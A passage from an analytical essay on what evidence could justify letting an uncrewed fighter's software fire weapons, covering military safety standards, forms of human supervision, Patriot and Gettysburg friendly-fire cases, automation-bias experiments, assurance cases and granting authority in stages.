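These words mean something different in Directive 3000.09. A jet that chose its own targets but had an independent interlock would be autonomous under the directive and probably semi-autonomous under the safety standard. The interlock would not by itself reduce the required analysis, because the first two rows require the same analysis. The third row requires less, but only if the backups are independent, which would be hard to claim if the agent and interlock shared a sensor.

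The standard fits learned software poorly, because analyzing the code would reveal almost nothing about which aircraft a network would classify as hostile. At another NDIA conference, in 2023, a speaker noted that the standard contained no guidance on AI or machine learning. According to a later NDIA briefing, an amendment in September 2023 served the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm, and a working group will recommend whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace parts of it.

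A programme can proceed without completing the analysis, but in the first two cases in the table it must then record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The manager can pay for the missing work, or prepare a formal assessment and ask the proper authority to accept the risk. A representative of the units that will use the weapon must formally agree before anyone accepts a high risk.

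## Does a human supervisor make up for what testing cannot show?

The military safety standard ranks procedures and training as the weakest safeguards, and a human supervisor depends on both. A supervisor can stop a wrong shot that testers never anticipated, but only if they have information the software lacks and time to act on it. In 2003, American crews were supervising the Patriot air-defence missiles that shot down two friendly jets and killed three aircrew. Experiments since then suggest that people catch most of a machine's mistakes in simple tasks, though perhaps not enough to make up for weak software.

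### Consent, veto and advance approval

A person can supervise a weapon in three ways. With consent, the software proposes a target and can't fire until the person agrees. With a veto, it fires unless the person stops it. With advance approval, a commander permits attacks on a class of target in a zone for a set time, and nobody reviews the individual shots. The Air Force has promised to require consent for its CCAs, but the April 2026 targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI acts under human monitoring, which is closer to a veto.

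| Form of supervision | What the person may know that the software doesn't | Time to use it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each shot | Radio calls, a wingman's sighting, a change of plan | Usually seconds | The jet holds fire |
| Veto | The same, if the person is paying attention | From the software's warning until launch | The jet fires |
| Advance approval | Flight schedules, closed airspace, the commander's aims | Hours beforehand, but none at the moment of firing | The jet fires |

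A supervisor's extra knowledge has to come from outside the software. A pilot might hear on the radio that a damaged friendly jet is returning with a failed transponder, and refuse a shot that looks justified on the screen. But a pilot who sees only a symbol for a hostile aircraft cannot check whether the symbol is right. Patriot operators had a similar problem with a control station that, according to MIT Technology Review, displays the computers' conclusions as icons. To judge a conclusion, a supervisor needs some of the evidence for it, such as the aircraft's earlier path and its replies to radio queries.

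A commander who approves attacks in advance has more time to think, but the information can become outdated before the aircraft fires. A flight schedule that was accurate at 9:00, for example, won't show an airliner that diverts around a storm at 9:30.

### Four aircraft in fifty seconds

Suppose an uncrewed jet and four unidentified aircraft are 30 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres a second. They will meet in 50 seconds. A supervisor who needs 15 seconds to review each aircraft needs 60 seconds for all four, so at least one will go unreviewed.

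The jet also has to fire before they meet. If it must launch while the aircraft are still 12 kilometres apart, the supervisor has 30 seconds, just enough for two reviews. A radio delay of one second in each direction cuts this to 28 seconds, enough for only one. If jamming blocks the link for the first 14 seconds as well, the supervisor can't finish even one.

A supervisor's veto gives the least protection when many aircraft arrive together, because the jet fires at every aircraft the supervisor has not reviewed. Most of its shots then involve no human judgement, even though a supervisor is on duty. If the jet instead needs the supervisor's consent to fire, it holds fire on the unreviewed aircraft, and an enemy among them may shoot first.

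Four supervisors working at once could review all four aircraft in 15 seconds, but an air force that needed four people for each uncrewed jet would lose much of the jet's benefit. Starting the review at 60 kilometres would give the supervisor 50 more seconds, though the evidence about an aircraft's identity is often weaker at that distance. The supervisor could save time by treating the four as one group, but that would repeat the mistake pilots already make of assuming that any aircraft flying with an enemy is hostile.

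### A Tornado that looked like a missile

*Patriot Wars*, by an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, describes the system's two operating modes (Hawley, 2017). An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft that could be mistaken for missiles.

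*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) describes how a Patriot battery shot down one of two British Tornado jets returning to an air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When the jet began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming straight towards them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

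The battery's crew had little information that the computer lacked. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query, though an IFF without power might not have replied to that either. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

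The British inquiry found several contributory causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were far too broad for a war with Iraq because engineers had based them on weapons from all over the world. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but their training discouraged waiting.

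The American investigation was more forgiving, blaming the misidentification on the failed transponder and finding that the crew had followed the rules without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Both findings may be correct, but transponders do fail, and a human supervisor who can't cope when they do adds little to the software.

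### A second look that failed

After the Tornado's loss, Hawley writes, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before each launch. On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s were returning to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery mistook one jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident". The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

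Hawley instead attributes the track to radar interference and says there was no ballistic missile. In his account, the officer in charge told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the supposed ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

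These accounts conflict over whether anyone meant to order a launch. Hawley took part in the Army's later study of the human errors, but he was writing 14 years after the event. Central Command's summary doesn't explain how trained operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, but interference would help explain it. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report was hardly independent evidence and should not have made the operators much more confident. If Hawley is right about the order, the human veto failed because the supervisor didn't know, or forgot, what the machine would do next.

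### Why supervision failed

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot missile defense system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust its software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

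Two mistaken shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about 1 in 20,500, slightly better than the limit of 1 in 20,000 used in the earlier examples. The rate per encounter was even lower, because many aircraft must have passed several batteries. Yet by Hawley's count, two of the eleven engagements, nearly a fifth, were against friendly aircraft. The share was that high despite the very low error rate because there were so few enemy missiles to engage.

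The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley is less hopeful because he thinks people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, since they check it less, lose practice and take longer to step in. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

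Training had made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. Hawley adds that crews qualified by completing rote drills. After the shootdowns, the Army taught operators to question the system's classifications, but it didn't lengthen training much. Similar mistakes occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

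Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it, rather than from the technology. The Tornado case involved both, because the crew trusted a wrong classification that came from criteria engineers had written.

### When the crew overruled the machine

Teaching crews to distrust the machine would not solve the problem. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

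They may overrate Aegis, since sailors still had to interpret much of its display. But if the displayed data were largely right, a crew that trusted the data more would have been less likely to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, needed to trust its computer less. A supervisor has to tell these cases apart at the time, which is much harder than following a general rule to trust or distrust the machine.

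### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Both are fairly easy to study, because experimenters can decide in advance which advice will be wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to classify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds and ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most timed rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

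People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, but less than two points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. These figures are not error rates, because changing an answer was sometimes right.

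Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated civilians from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

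The civilians had scored only 52% in untimed practice, barely better than guessing, so it made sense for many of them to take advice. The cadets had scored 77%. Adjusting for practice scores accounts for some of this difference, but the surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI. The experiment therefore supports the idea that military training helps, but doesn't prove it.

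Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of the trials and civilians in 45.1%, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. Both figures are probably too high. Four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with advice, and the paper reports 516. That count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. For the same reason, the 8.3% may understate how often wrong advice persuades someone who started out right.

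The task was also easier than supervising in air combat would be. Participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and in the easier rounds they could check the advice against the picture. A pilot supervising an uncrewed jet would usually see the software's classification first and might never see the aircraft being classified. The experiment also couldn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, which is a serious danger when a supervisor has only a veto.

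Very accurate software may make its supervisors less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more errors from relying too much on automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, an air force can't measure how well supervisors catch mistakes with a poor early version of the software and assume the result will hold for a better one.

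Serving soldiers may be more sceptical. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of an AI system used to recommend targets. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve strikes when human intelligence officers supplied the information. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

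His team found no evidence of automation bias, though he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study is good evidence against the claim that soldiers always approve whatever a machine recommends. But a lower approval rate doesn't show that people reject the right recommendations, since rejecting strikes at random would also lower it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of decisions about lethal force in which the findings suggest that people sometimes don't consider an AI tool's data at all.

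How much people say they trust AI is a poor guide to what they will do. The cadets and civilians had nearly the same average score on a trust questionnaire, 0.61 and 0.59 out of 1, but the civilians were about twice as likely to follow wrong advice. DARPA's dogfighting programme tried to measure trust more directly, using cockpit sensors to record pilots' physical responses to the software. Testers might be able to tell from such readings that a pilot had stopped checking the software before a mistake made it obvious. But a pilot may be calm because the software is working well or because he hasn't noticed that it isn't, so testers also need to know whether the software was right at that moment.

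### What a supervisor can still add

A human supervisor can be worth keeping even if people are no better than software at classifying aircraft, because people can use information that nobody thought to connect to the software. When the USS Gettysburg fired at the Super Hornets, people on the carrier presumably knew that its jets were returning. A supervisor in touch with them could have stopped the shots without better radar.

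People can also decide not to attack a lawful target. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but doesn't require them, and that armed forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons. A pilot might let a damaged enemy bomber fly home, or hold fire because a ceasefire seems near. Software could do the same only if its designers had foreseen the situation or somebody sent it new orders.

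Consent also makes a particular person responsible for each shot, and investigators can ask what that person knew. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they had enough time and information to decide. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging him in hindsight, and Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. A supervisor who has 30 seconds to judge four aircraft could be blamed for decisions that software had effectively made.

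The strongest argument for supervision may be that people can stop a series of errors. Fifty jets with the same software could all make the same mistake on the same day. If every shot needs 15 seconds of review, one supervisor can approve no more than four wrong shots a minute, and commanders can withdraw permission from the whole fleet once they discover the fault. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. They launched no more missiles in that campaign. The restriction did no harm, because no more Iraqi missiles came either.

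Stopping a series of mistakes depends on discovering the first one quickly and correcting its cause. The Army already knew about the Tornado shootdown when its crews shot down the F/A-18 less than two weeks later. If Hawley's account is correct, the standby arrangement meant to prevent another mistake helped cause the F/A-18 shootdown.

### Testing the human and the software together

An air force can't work out how safe a supervised weapon is by testing the software and assuming the supervisor will catch its mistakes. The software in the interlock example wrongly requests a shot in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. If supervisors accepted 8.3% of these requests (the estimated rate for the cadets), about 1 encounter in 12,000 would end in a wrong shot. At the civilians' rate of 18.2%, about 1 in 5,500 would. Supervision would greatly reduce the number of wrong shots in both cases, but neither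 rate would meet the limit of 1 in 20,000.

To meet it, supervisors would have to catch 95% of the wrong recommendations, the same share as the interlock. Testers can measure this by planting wrong recommendations among right ones in a simulator. As with the interlock, catching 59 out of 59 would give 95% confidence, as would catching 92 out of 93 if the test allowed for one miss from the start. The trials should involve many supervisors, because testers would learn little about the others from one excellent officer who caught all 59.

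Wrong recommendations should be rare in the test. A supervisor who expects half the recommendations to be wrong will check every one, but one who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations may become less alert. If one recommendation in 50 is wrong, a test that includes 59 wrong ones requires 2,950 recommendations, which take about 12 hours to review at 15 seconds each. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the review takes about 246 hours, which is still feasible if dozens of supervisors share the work.

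Testers should also plant mistakes that the software really makes. If they invent a crude error, such as labelling a slow airliner a fighter, supervisors may catch it easily but still fail to notice when the software mistakes a friendly jet with a failed transponder for an enemy. Searches in simulation and hostile testing can supply realistic examples. Supervisors should see these on the displays they will use in service, with the same radio delays and number of aircraft to watch.

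Testers also have to report the share of correct recommendations that supervisors reject. If software finds 95% of hostile aircraft and its supervisor rejects 30% of its correct recommendations, the pair will attack only 66.5% of the hostile aircraft. Running the same encounters with the software alone and with people alone would show whether the pair does better than either.

If a human supervisor can veto the AI's shots, the test has to measure how often supervisors stop a wrong shot in time. A supervisor who notices a mistake two seconds after launch should count as having missed it unless they can still abort the missile.

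Testers should repeat the exercise after each major software update, because experienced supervisors learn to look for the old version's errors and may miss new ones. An officer who knows that the software sometimes mistakes tankers for bombers will carefully check every aircraft it labels a bomber. If the next version starts mistaking training jets for fighters, that officer may approve an attack on a "fighter" without checking it as carefully.

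## What combination of evidence would justify giving software authority to fire?

No single kind of evidence could justify letting software choose a target and fire at it. Successful trials cover only the conditions tested, proofs cover only rules that engineers can write down, and supervisors miss some mistakes. Engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Such a case could probably justify letting an uncrewed fighter shoot down cruise missiles over open sea. It might justify letting the fighter fire in a zone closed to other aircraft, but it would not justify an attack on a vehicle near civilians.

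### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide an assurance case into claims, evidence, and an argument for why test evidence supports a claim about the system in service. After reviewing 240 testing practices, they concluded that the argument is the weakest of the three for AI agents. HAVE HEAT has a similar weakness. Its 27 intercepts are evidence, and "the software can find enemy jets" is a claim, but someone still has to explain why a partner's training jet is a good stand-in for an enemy who is trying to hide.

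Richard and colleagues studied agents that use tools and keep memories, not conventional machine learning, so their findings apply more directly to a command network that picks targets for a jet than to software with fixed weights on the jet itself. Once such a network has accumulated memories from missions, it differs somewhat from the system that testers examined.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a NASA report that called the assurance case the most suitable method for increasingly autonomous systems. But *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes critics' claim that such cases tend to suffer from confirmation bias. A team that wants its weapon approved will look for evidence in its favour. One remedy is to write down, before testing, what findings would defeat each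 claim, and to pay an independent team to look for them.

The University of York has published two guides to building these cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) deals with a single learned component, such as the program that identifies aircraft. Its six stages cover the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and installation. Each requirement has to be specific enough to test. In the guide's example, engineers turn "identify pedestrians near a crossing" into a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that would fit. For a fighter, "don't shoot at friendly aircraft" might become "flag no more than 1 in 20,000 non-hostile aircraft as hostile", with a list of the aircraft types, viewing angles and transponder faults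 it must cover.

AMLAS focuses on programs that learn from fixed sets of labelled examples, so it suits identification better than manoeuvring. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, 2025) adapts AMLAS to agents that learn by trial and reward, but demonstrates this on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding.

The other guide, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole machine. It starts from the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, then argues separately about its stated operating conditions and about everything outside them. It relies on someone else to have defined "sufficiently safe". It also omits legal and ethical questions, groups of cooperating machines, and checks after the system enters service. An air force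 would have to add all of these for jets that fly in formation and carry missiles.

### A case for an uncrewed fighter

Suppose the top claim is that, under stated operating conditions, the jet will make no more than one wrong engagement in 20,000 encounters with non-hostile aircraft and miss no more than 5% of hostile ones. The table gives five claims that would support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
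|---|---|---|
| The software rarely flags a non-hostile aircraft | Encounters logged on crewed fighters, staged hard cases with real sensors, attempts to deceive it | A type of friendly or civilian aircraft that it repeatedly flags |
| The jet notices when it has left its operating conditions, and holds fire | Tests that cross the boundary, including gradual equipment failures | It keeps requesting shots after its IFF has failed |
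| The interlock blocks most wrong requests | A proof of its logic, a separate launch circuit, tests with errors that engineers cause on purpose | One fault that misleads both the software and the interlock |
| Supervisors stop most of the wrong shots that remain | Planted errors, with realistic displays, delays and workloads | Supervisors approve the errors when several aircraft arrive together |
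| The air force notices when any of these claims stops being true | A log of every request, and an officer with the power to stop the firing | A wrong engagement that comes to light only because an outsider reports it |

The claim about leaving the operating conditions can easily matter most. Suppose that inside those conditions, with the interlock and supervisor working, one encounter in 100,000 ends in a wrong shot. When the jet is outside them and hasn't noticed, one in 100 does. If *u* is the share of encounters that happen outside without the jet noticing, the overall rate is

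(1 − *u*) × 1/100,000 + *u* × 1/100

This stays below 1 in 20,000 only if *u* is below about 0.4%, or one encounter in 250. Even perfect performance inside the conditions would raise that limit only to 0.5%. A programme in this position would gain little from better identification software and much more from detecting failed equipment and unfamiliar traffic.

Each supporting claim also needs stronger evidence than the top claim. If each of five tests has a 5% chance of passing a false claim, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 25%. To keep the total at or below 5%, each test needs 99% confidence. That raises the number of failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 20,000 from about 60,000 to 92,000.

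### Compared with what?

The limit of 1 in 20,000 comes from an invented example, so officials would have to choose the actual limit. AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) suggests drawing on existing systems and standards, and on the views of people who know the work.

A limit of zero mistaken engagements is not useful, because only a weapon that never fires can be sure to meet it. Existing automated defences are also a poor standard. In 2003, Patriot had a low error rate per sortie, but nearly a fifth of its engagements were mistakes.

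Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a yardstick for military AI. That would rule out comparing the software with pilots, though the comparison seems natural because a pilot would otherwise make the decision to fire. They argue that AI fails in ways unpredictably different from human failures, so it should meet the kind of limits society sets for other dangerous technology. They have a point, because a fleet with the same software can repeat one mistake in a way that a group of pilots rarely would.

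Risk limits borrowed from other technologies also need care. Khlaaf and Myers West cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who recommended an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people. If a million people flew through a region in a year, that bound would permit 100 deaths, or roughly one small airliner. Hardly anyone would accept a weapon that shot down an airliner every year. A sensible limit therefore has to cover both each traveller's average risk and the chance of a single event that kills many people.

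Khlaaf and Myers West want democratic institutions to set such limits, with technologists supplying only the estimates. For a fighter, it seems best to require both an absolute limit, set by people outside the programme, and a record at least as good as that of pilots in the same encounters. The comparison alone would allow poor software wherever pilots also did poorly, and an air force that applied only the absolute limit might replace pilots who were doing better than the software.

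### The human record

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) describes a series of failures. The crew of a radar surveillance plane knew that the helicopters were in the area, but nobody told the fighter pilots, even after they twice told that crew they couldn't identify the helicopters electronically. Each pilot then flew past once, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see the markings. The lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, and his wingman couldn't confirm this but didn't say so. Operation officials later told GAO that the pilots had no reason to hurry.

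The crew of the USS Gettysburg had a reason to hurry in December 2024, because the Houthis were attacking. After the cruiser fired at returning Super Hornets, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it. Observers aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

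Such cases are hard to turn into an error rate. If one Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the three American F-15Es in March 2026, then in these three incidents people fired at seven friendly aircraft, destroyed six, and made perhaps three separate mistakes. Any of these numbers could be the numerator. The denominator should be the number of times people encountered a friendly aircraft, including the times they held fire, but investigators seldom have a reason to count those.

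Even with an exact count of encounters, three mistakes would be too few to estimate the mistake rate precisely. The 95% range for the expected number of mistakes runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the highest plausible rate would be about 14 times the lowest.

The rate also changes with equipment and training, so a rate from 2024 might not describe crews today. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million to correct faults in the combat system that the cruiser shares with other warships, TWZ reports. The public record also has gaps. The Navy blacked out many of its conclusions about the Gettysburg. In the Black Hawk case, GAO found that the head of the Air Force's investigation had wrongly blamed the failed electronic identification on the helicopters using an incorrect code. The Pentagon also prevented GAO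 from interviewing key officials.

Air forces can compare pilots and software better by giving both the same staged encounters. Suppose the pilots alone get nine encounters wrong and the software alone gets three wrong. If the two were equally prone to error, the software would still do at least this well in about 7% of tests with 12 such disagreements, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Pilots also know that nobody will die in a test, so they may judge an unknown aircraft more calmly than they would in a war.

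### Cruise missiles over open sea

Authority to fire is easier to justify for software flying an uncrewed jet that defends ships against cruise missiles. There are usually fewer bystanders than over land, a missile has nobody aboard, and waiting for a person's consent may lead to the loss of a ship. Testers can also disconnect the weapons and use target drones to stand in for the missiles and friendly jets for the bystanders.

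The case for giving software authority to fire would have to rule out the Gettysburg's mistake. Suppose 20 missiles and two friendly jets are approaching, so the odds that any one of them is a missile are 10 to 1. Missiles never answer an IFF query, and friendly jets fail to answer one time in 100. If a contact doesn't answer, the odds that it is a missile rise to 1,000 to 1. But if the defender's own IFF has failed, no contact answers and the odds are still 10 to 1. Software that doesn't detect the failure will overestimate the odds a hundredfold.

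Whether 10 to 1 is enough depends on what else could stop the missile. If the ship has no other defence left, firing might save many sailors at a smaller risk to a two-person crew, but holding fire might be better if the ship's guns and decoys are still available. The software therefore needs information about the other defences as well as data from its own sensors.

It looks possible to justify giving software authority to fire on this mission if its IFF is checked regularly, it has current positions for every friendly jet, and the tests include jets returning to the carrier during an attack. The case would fail if the friendly positions came over a data link as unreliable as the Gettysburg's.

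### A zone closed to other aircraft

Much of the case for letting software take a long-range shot in a closed zone depends on the zone really being closed. The F-15s shot down the Black Hawks in a restricted zone. The coalition had banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq, and the F-15s were supposed to enter first and search for hostile aircraft, so the pilots had little reason to expect friendly helicopters. As one of its corrections, the military later added Black Hawk flight times to the daily schedule of air missions.

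Suppose the commander accepts one wrong shot in 1,000. If the software fires at everything in the zone, no more than one entrant in 1,000 can be friendly or civilian. If it first identifies aircraft, and it catches 95% of hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the commander can tolerate about 87 non-hostile entrants in 1,000. Even mediocre identification therefore leaves much more room for error about who is in the zone.

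That calculation assumes strays are no harder to identify than other friendly aircraft, but they probably are harder. A damaged jet may enter the zone because its navigation has failed, and the same damage may have disabled its transponder. If the software wrongly flagged half of these aircraft, the commander could tolerate only about two in 1,000.

A long-range shot also rules out visual identification, a safeguard that pilots often rely on. A former fighter pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* says that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by sight. Software that fires from beyond visual range needs another way to identify the target, such as data from a radar plane that has tracked it since it took off from an enemy base.

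Giving the software authority to fire could be justified while an officer keeps the zone closed, checks it against every flight schedule, and can cancel the software's permission as soon as an unscheduled aircraft enters. It would no longer be justified if commanders kept relying on a closure that nobody was checking.

### A vehicle near civilians

Attacking a vehicle on a road is much harder. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 vehicles in a district are hostile. Software that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 100 harmless vehicles and 9.5 hostile ones, so more than nine in ten of its shots would be aimed at harmless vehicles. Even if it met the strict limit of wrongly flagging 1 in 20,000, about one shot in 20 would be.

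Civilian drivers have no transponders, fighters may use the same pickup trucks as farmers, and a driver's route may be the only evidence of whose side he is on. The interlock can't check a list of civilian positions, because no such list exists. A supervisor could help by studying the vehicle for an hour, but then a person would really be making the decision.

Testers would also struggle to score the results. A strike on the right vehicle may still be unlawful because of people nearby, and experienced officers could disagree about whether it was. Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate an error rate, so the top claim has no meaning.

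### Objections that no error rate answers

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are near a target. To decide whether their deaths would be excessive, somebody has to judge how much the target matters that day.

Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, has argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that their legality depends on how commanders use them. A commander could set a cautious limit on civilian harm in advance. Such a limit works well over open sea, where expected civilian harm is often close to zero, but badly for a vehicle whose military importance may change when a passenger gets out.

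Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control. It argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by such a weapon, because the commander didn't choose the victim and the programmers couldn't have foreseen the attack. Defenders of these weapons reply that the commander is responsible for making sure the weapon is used only where its behaviour is well understood.

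An assurance case makes that reply stronger, because a named officer can sign for each claim, such as that a zone is closed. The problem remains because software may still make a mistake that no one had reason to expect. But people often escape responsibility for their own mistakes too. After the Black Hawk shootdown, military commands investigated 14 officers. One stood trial and was acquitted, one received a reprimand as formal punishment, nine received administrative letters, and three faced no action, according to GAO.

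The objection from dignity is that a person should not die because a machine matched him to a pattern, without any human having considered his life. This objection would remain even if software never made a mistake. KSL reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has raised concerns about "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". The committee wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest.

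Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines could eventually respect the law of war better than soldiers do, partly because they don't act from fear or anger and don't have to fire early to save themselves. If he is right, insisting on a human decision would lead to more innocent deaths. That is a serious reply, but no published trial of a combat aircraft has tested his claim. Others might add that a pilot who fires at a symbol on a screen hardly considers the enemy's life either, although the pilot could still choose to spare it.

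People who accept the dignity objection don't have to oppose all three missions. The objection doesn't apply to shooting down a missile, applies somewhat to attacking a crewed fighter in a closed zone, and applies most strongly to attacking a vehicle because of who seems to be inside.

### Granting authority in steps

An air force can give software authority gradually. Richard and colleagues recommend fielding such systems in stages, specifying the conditions under which the evidence is no longer valid and naming who is responsible for what remains uncertain. The table applies this to an uncrewed fighter.

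| What the software may do | Evidence needed first | When it loses the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Record what it would have attacked, with weapons disconnected | Safe flight | The software changes, and the count of clean trials starts again |
| Propose targets, and fire only with a person's consent | Enough logged encounters, and tests of supervisors with planted errors | Supervisors approve too many planted errors |
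| Shoot down missiles over open sea unless a person stops it | Clean tests with friendly jets returning during an attack | Its IFF check fails, or the positions of friendly jets are out of date |
| Attack aircraft in a closed zone unless a person stops it | Proof that the closure works, and tests against an enemy who tries to deceive it | An unscheduled aircraft enters, or the closure order expires |

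The CCA firing of July 2026 tested only part of the second row, because a person chose the target without the software proposing one. A good record in one row is only partial evidence for the next. A thousand correct shots at cruise missiles would be little evidence that the software can distinguish a friendly fighter from a hostile one.

Wrong requests that the interlock blocks can warn commanders of a problem before anybody gets hurt. Suppose tests showed that the software makes one wrong request per 1,000 encounters, but in service the interlock blocks five wrong requests in the first 1,000. If the true rate hadn't changed, the chance of five or more would be only about 0.4%. Commanders could then suspend the software, probably before a wrong request had got past the interlock. They would get no such warning of errors that the interlock fails to block.

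Withdrawing permission to fire also has to work faster than it did in the Gettysburg case. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, and almost five minutes later the order to stop still hadn't come. Permission should therefore expire automatically. Limiting the whole formation to two missiles until a person renews permission would cap the damage from a shared fault, even if nobody noticed it in time. But the limit would also leave the formation unable to stop a third incoming missile in a heavy attack, so commanders would have to raise it when defending ships and keep it low when attacking aircraft.

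After a wrong engagement, the software should regain authority to fire only once the programme has fixed the fault and explained why its assurance case missed it. The same gap in the argument may have left other faults undetected.
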